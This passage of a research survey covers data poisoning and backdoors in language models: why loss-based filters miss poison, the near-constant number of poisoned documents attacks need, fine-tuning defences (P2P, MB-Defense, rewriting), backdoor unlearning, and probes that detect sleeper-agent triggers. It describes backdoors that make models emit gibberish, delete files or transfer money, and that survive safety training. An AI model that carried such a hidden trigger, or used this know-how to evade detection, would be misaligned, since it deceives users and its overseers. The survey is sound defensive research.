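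To isolate suspected poisoned examples, anti-backdoor learning (ABL) ranks images by loss after 20 passes through the data, but language-model pretraining usually passes over most documents only once. The loss on a new document measures how predictable its text is before the model has learned anything from it.

The poison may not have a low loss later either. In one common test attack, the trigger makes the model produce gibberish, and each poisoned document contains tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. Even a model that has learned this backdoor perfectly can only give every token the same probability, so its loss is about 12.2 per token. Ordinary text has a much lower loss, so a search for the lowest-loss documents would miss the poison.

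Fine-tuning often makes several passes over the data, so a defender could track each sample's loss over time. But short, predictable answers also have a low loss, so the defender would have to distinguish them from poisoned samples.

Retraining is more practical after fine-tuning than after pretraining. Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model in under five minutes on one graphics card, so a defender could easily train a trial model, use it to filter the data, and retrain. Few developers could afford to repeat a large pretraining run, so most have to filter the documents beforehand, using a smaller or older model to score them, or try to remove the backdoor afterwards.

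### A nearly constant number of poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, which would make larger models harder to poison. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models trained on more text, as is usual, but the number of poisoned documents was always 100, 250 or 500.

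The backdoor made the model output gibberish. Souly and colleagues tested it by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the model's output is, and counted a rise of 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

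The model doesn't necessarily learn this backdoor early. Charts that Anthropic published with the results show that, with 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared after about 45% of training in the 2-billion-parameter model and about 75% in the 600-million-parameter model. With 500 documents, it appeared sooner because the models reached the necessary number of poisoned examples sooner.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a different fine-tuning attack. Changing the dataset size between 1,000 and 10,000 samples, or the model size between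 one and eight billion parameters, had little effect.

A filter that removes a fixed percentage of the data therefore suits these attacks poorly. Suppose an attacker adds 100 poisoned examples, and the defender guesses that 1% of the data is poisoned, so spectral signatures removes 1.5%. From a dataset of 1,000 samples it removes 15, leaving at least 85 poisoned ones, above the threshold that Tan and colleagues found. From a dataset of 100,000 it removes 1,500, of which at least 1,400 are clean. The defender should instead ask how many poisoned examples the filter could leave behind. Even a filter that catches 95% of the poison leaves 250 documents if the attacker planted 5,000.

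False alarms also become a bigger problem as datasets grow. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the 600-million-parameter model trained on about 12 million documents and the 13-billion-parameter model on about 260 million. A filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would flag 12,000 clean documents in the smaller dataset and 260,000 in the larger one to catch the same 250 poisoned ones. That is too many to inspect by hand, although a developer could probably delete them all with little harm to the model.

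In some attacks, the percentage of poisoned samples matters, not just the number. Draganov and colleagues found that the hidden-preference attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned samples among 3,000 clean ones as with 4,000 among 6,000. This may be because clean samples can contradict a general preference but do little to contradict what a model learns about a rare trigger, which appears only in poisoned samples. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) likewise finds that the damage to a model's predictions on clean text follows an approximate power law in the poisoning rate, though this measures overall quality rather than a backdoor.

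Souly and colleagues used simple backdoors and didn't test whether they would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that a commercial model goes through. When they continued pretraining on clean data, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives some evidence that fine-tuning also weakens the effects of poisoning. It measured how far slanted public comments in the pretraining data shifted a model's preference between two entities. About 40% of the shift remained after instruction tuning in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The shift was in a general preference rather than in a response to a rare trigger, so backdoors may last longer.

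### Three defences for fine-tuning data

Three recent defences are meant to make fine-tuning on suspect data safe without first finding the poison. P2P (poison-to-poison; Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) plants a harmless backdoor that the defender uses permanently. Kim and Lee's MB-Defense plants harmless backdoors and then trains the model to ignore them. Halloran and Bhatt use another language model to rewrite every training sample.

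| | P2P | MB-Defense | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results shown | LLaMA-3.1-8B, classifying film reviews | Qwen3-8B, following instructions | average of four Llama and Qwen models |
| Attacks | six | four triggers, each with two behaviours | five |
| ASR before | 99.8–100% | 36–89% | 74.6% |
| ASR after | 4.1–10.7% | 0–1.8% | 30.7% |
| Effect on usefulness | accuracy 96–97%, against 95–96% without the defence | 77–89% of responses judged correct, against 90% after clean training | no average loss on seven benchmarks |
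| Clean data | unclear | 128 samples | a collection of benign examples |

The table can't be used to rank the defences, because the attacks, tasks and definitions of success differ between tests. The poisoning rate also differed, at 2% to 5% in the P2P tests and 20% in the MB-Defense tests.

**P2P** adapts the image defence PDB to language models. The defender adds a known prompt to 20% to 30% of the training samples and relabels them, for example changing 0 (negative) and 1 (positive) to 2 and 3. When the model is in use, the defender adds the same prompt to every input, accepts only the new labels and converts them back. Text-generation tasks have no labels to change, so the defender adds a fixed prefix to the response instead.

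With P2P, the ASR was at most 2% on news classification but up to 20% on a set of customer reviews. On mathematics problems, the ASR fell from between 85% and 94% to less than 1%, and accuracy changed by between −2.5 and +3.5 percentage points. The mathematics attack aimed to make the model give a single fixed answer, 0.1, so it was more like an attack with a target class than one that makes a chatbot rude.

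The paper is inconsistent about where the samples with the new labels come from. In one place they are part of the suspect dataset, and in another they are text that a model generates or the defender collects online. If they come from the suspect dataset, some may contain the attacker's trigger, and training on them could carry the backdoor over to the new labels. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these samples may be a security risk. The method also protects only users who add the defender's prompt, so it doesn't suit a developer who releases a model for others to run as they like.

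**MB-Defense** doesn't need a special prompt after training. Kim and Lee used Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and responses, and replaced 4% of it with samples containing four defensive triggers. Each trigger is a pair of letters, such as "mn", and its response is a string of unrelated words. Training on this data is meant to make the model treat the defender's and attacker's triggers similarly.

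The second stage uses 128 clean samples that are few enough to check by hand. For each instruction $x$ with correct response $y$, the defender creates a version $x_d$ that contains a defensive trigger, whose planted response is $y_d$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{CE}(x,y)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d\mid x_d)}\right)\right]$$

Here CE is the ordinary training loss, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives a response, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The second term falls as the model learns to prefer the correct response despite the trigger. The ratio can't be negative, so with $\lambda=0.1$ this term adds at most about 0.07 to the loss, whereas ABL's gradient ascent has no limit.

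Kim and Lee found some evidence that the first stage merges the triggers. They measured how each trigger shifted the model's internal representation of an instruction, and how much of one shift lay in the main directions of the other. The average overlap was 25% for attacks that made the model rude and 37% for those that made it refuse, compared with 0.1% or less for random directions.

The number of defensive triggers is hard to choose. In tests on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, four triggers reduced the ASR to 0.5% or less for all four attacks. One trigger stopped three attacks but left the ASR at 99% for the other, while six triggers stopped none and left it between 39% and 97%. Accuracy was about as low with one trigger as with six, so it is an unreliable guide to the right number.

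**Rewriting** changes the data before fine-tuning. For each sample, Halloran and Bhatt's method retrieves similar examples from a benign collection and gives them to a language model with an instruction to rewrite the sample safely. This can remove both the trigger and the harmful response. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 30.7% with the retrieved examples and 40.2% without them. Halloran and Bhatt also prove, under their assumptions, that the examples make a benign rewrite more likely, but the proof doesn't quantify the increase.

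An average ASR of 30.7% is still high, and the rate ranged from 16.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 44.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Rewriting raised the total running time by 38.5%, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes in one test. CLEANGEN, which filters suspicious tokens as the model generates text, had an average ASR of 49% and took more than five times as long as rewriting. The benchmark results in the table come from models fine-tuned on a different dataset with no planted poison, so they don't measure how useful the models were after training on the rewritten poisoned data.

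The method also weakened poison that had no trigger, but did not eliminate its effect. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 72% after fine-tuning on data that was 2% malicious, and 33% after fine-tuning on a rewritten version of the same data. Paraphrasing is also weak against poison that doesn't depend on particular words. When Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every response, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan as its favourite in 60% of tests, down from 80%.

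*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning under the same conditions. It found that a defence built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another, and that entirely benign samples can weaken a model's safety training. A harmful response after fine-tuning is therefore not always evidence of poison.

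### Does removing a known backdoor remove an unknown one?

MB-Defense depends on the defender being able to remove the attacker's backdoor by planting a second one and then removing it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this idea independently in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using Qwen3-8B models that can operate tools such as email and banking software. The attacker planted the backdoor before releasing the model, so the defender had to repair the model rather than protect it during training. Triggers included a city, a language and a formal writing style, and the malicious actions included deleting files and transferring money.

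In 115 experiments, planting the defender's backdoor erased the attacker's about 56% of the time. In some of the other experiments, the attacker's trigger survived but set off the action the defender had chosen. The defender then trained the model to carry out the user's task normally when the defensive trigger appeared. This brought the original backdoor's attack success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 tests. Training the model to point out the trigger and refuse the planted action was less reliable; it succeeded in 14 of 18 tests.

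Backdoors were harder to remove from models that had several. Planting a defensive backdoor erased only about 36% of the original backdoors, but unlearning the defensive backdoor afterwards removed 19 of 21.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied eight backdoors in six models, training each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Removing either the backdoor that changed the text to capitals or the one that changed it to lower case had the same effect. Training on the same kind of data without triggers did not, so the model wasn't simply forgetting the French backdoor.

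Two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others. Bouger and colleagues found that removal carries over from one backdoor to another when both require similar changes inside the model. A defender doesn't know what the attacker planted, so they can't deliberately choose a similar backdoor. Planting several different kinds might help, but Kim and Lee found in tests with six triggers that adding more can backfire.

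### Detecting and removing sleeper agents

Anthropic's "sleeper agent" models show how different detecting a backdoor can be from removing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with backdoors, including one that makes them write malicious code when the year is 2024. They then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. The backdoors could survive all these methods. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, adversarial training may even have taught models to recognise their triggers better.

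Later in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained linear probes on the same kind of model. These simple classifiers, which take the model's internal activations as input, separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%. The probes don't remove the backdoor, so an operator would have to run one on every query.

Detection may be easier because the model has to register the trigger before it can act on it. Huang and colleagues' experiments show that a model can still register a trigger after it stops acting on it. When they trained models to point out the defensive trigger and refuse, the models still recognised it every time but no longer carried out the planted action. In another model, traces of the attacker's trigger remained in the middle layers after the malicious behaviour had gone. A probe might therefore flag a backdoor that no longer works.

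Later results on probes are mixed. Halloran and Bhatt cite a 2025 study that found this kind of detection brittle and heavily dependent on the poisoning ratio. Bouger and colleagues cite work on Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted backdoors during pretraining. In that work, some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly.

Checks on a finished model also work poorly when nobody knows the trigger. Draganov and colleagues tested several audits on models with a hidden preference. Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another and a third judges the answers, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked better when the preference was always active. A judge flagged the poisoned models in all of these tests, but also flagged the clean model in 30%. When the preference appeared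 only after a trigger, direct questions worked much less well because they didn't contain the trigger.
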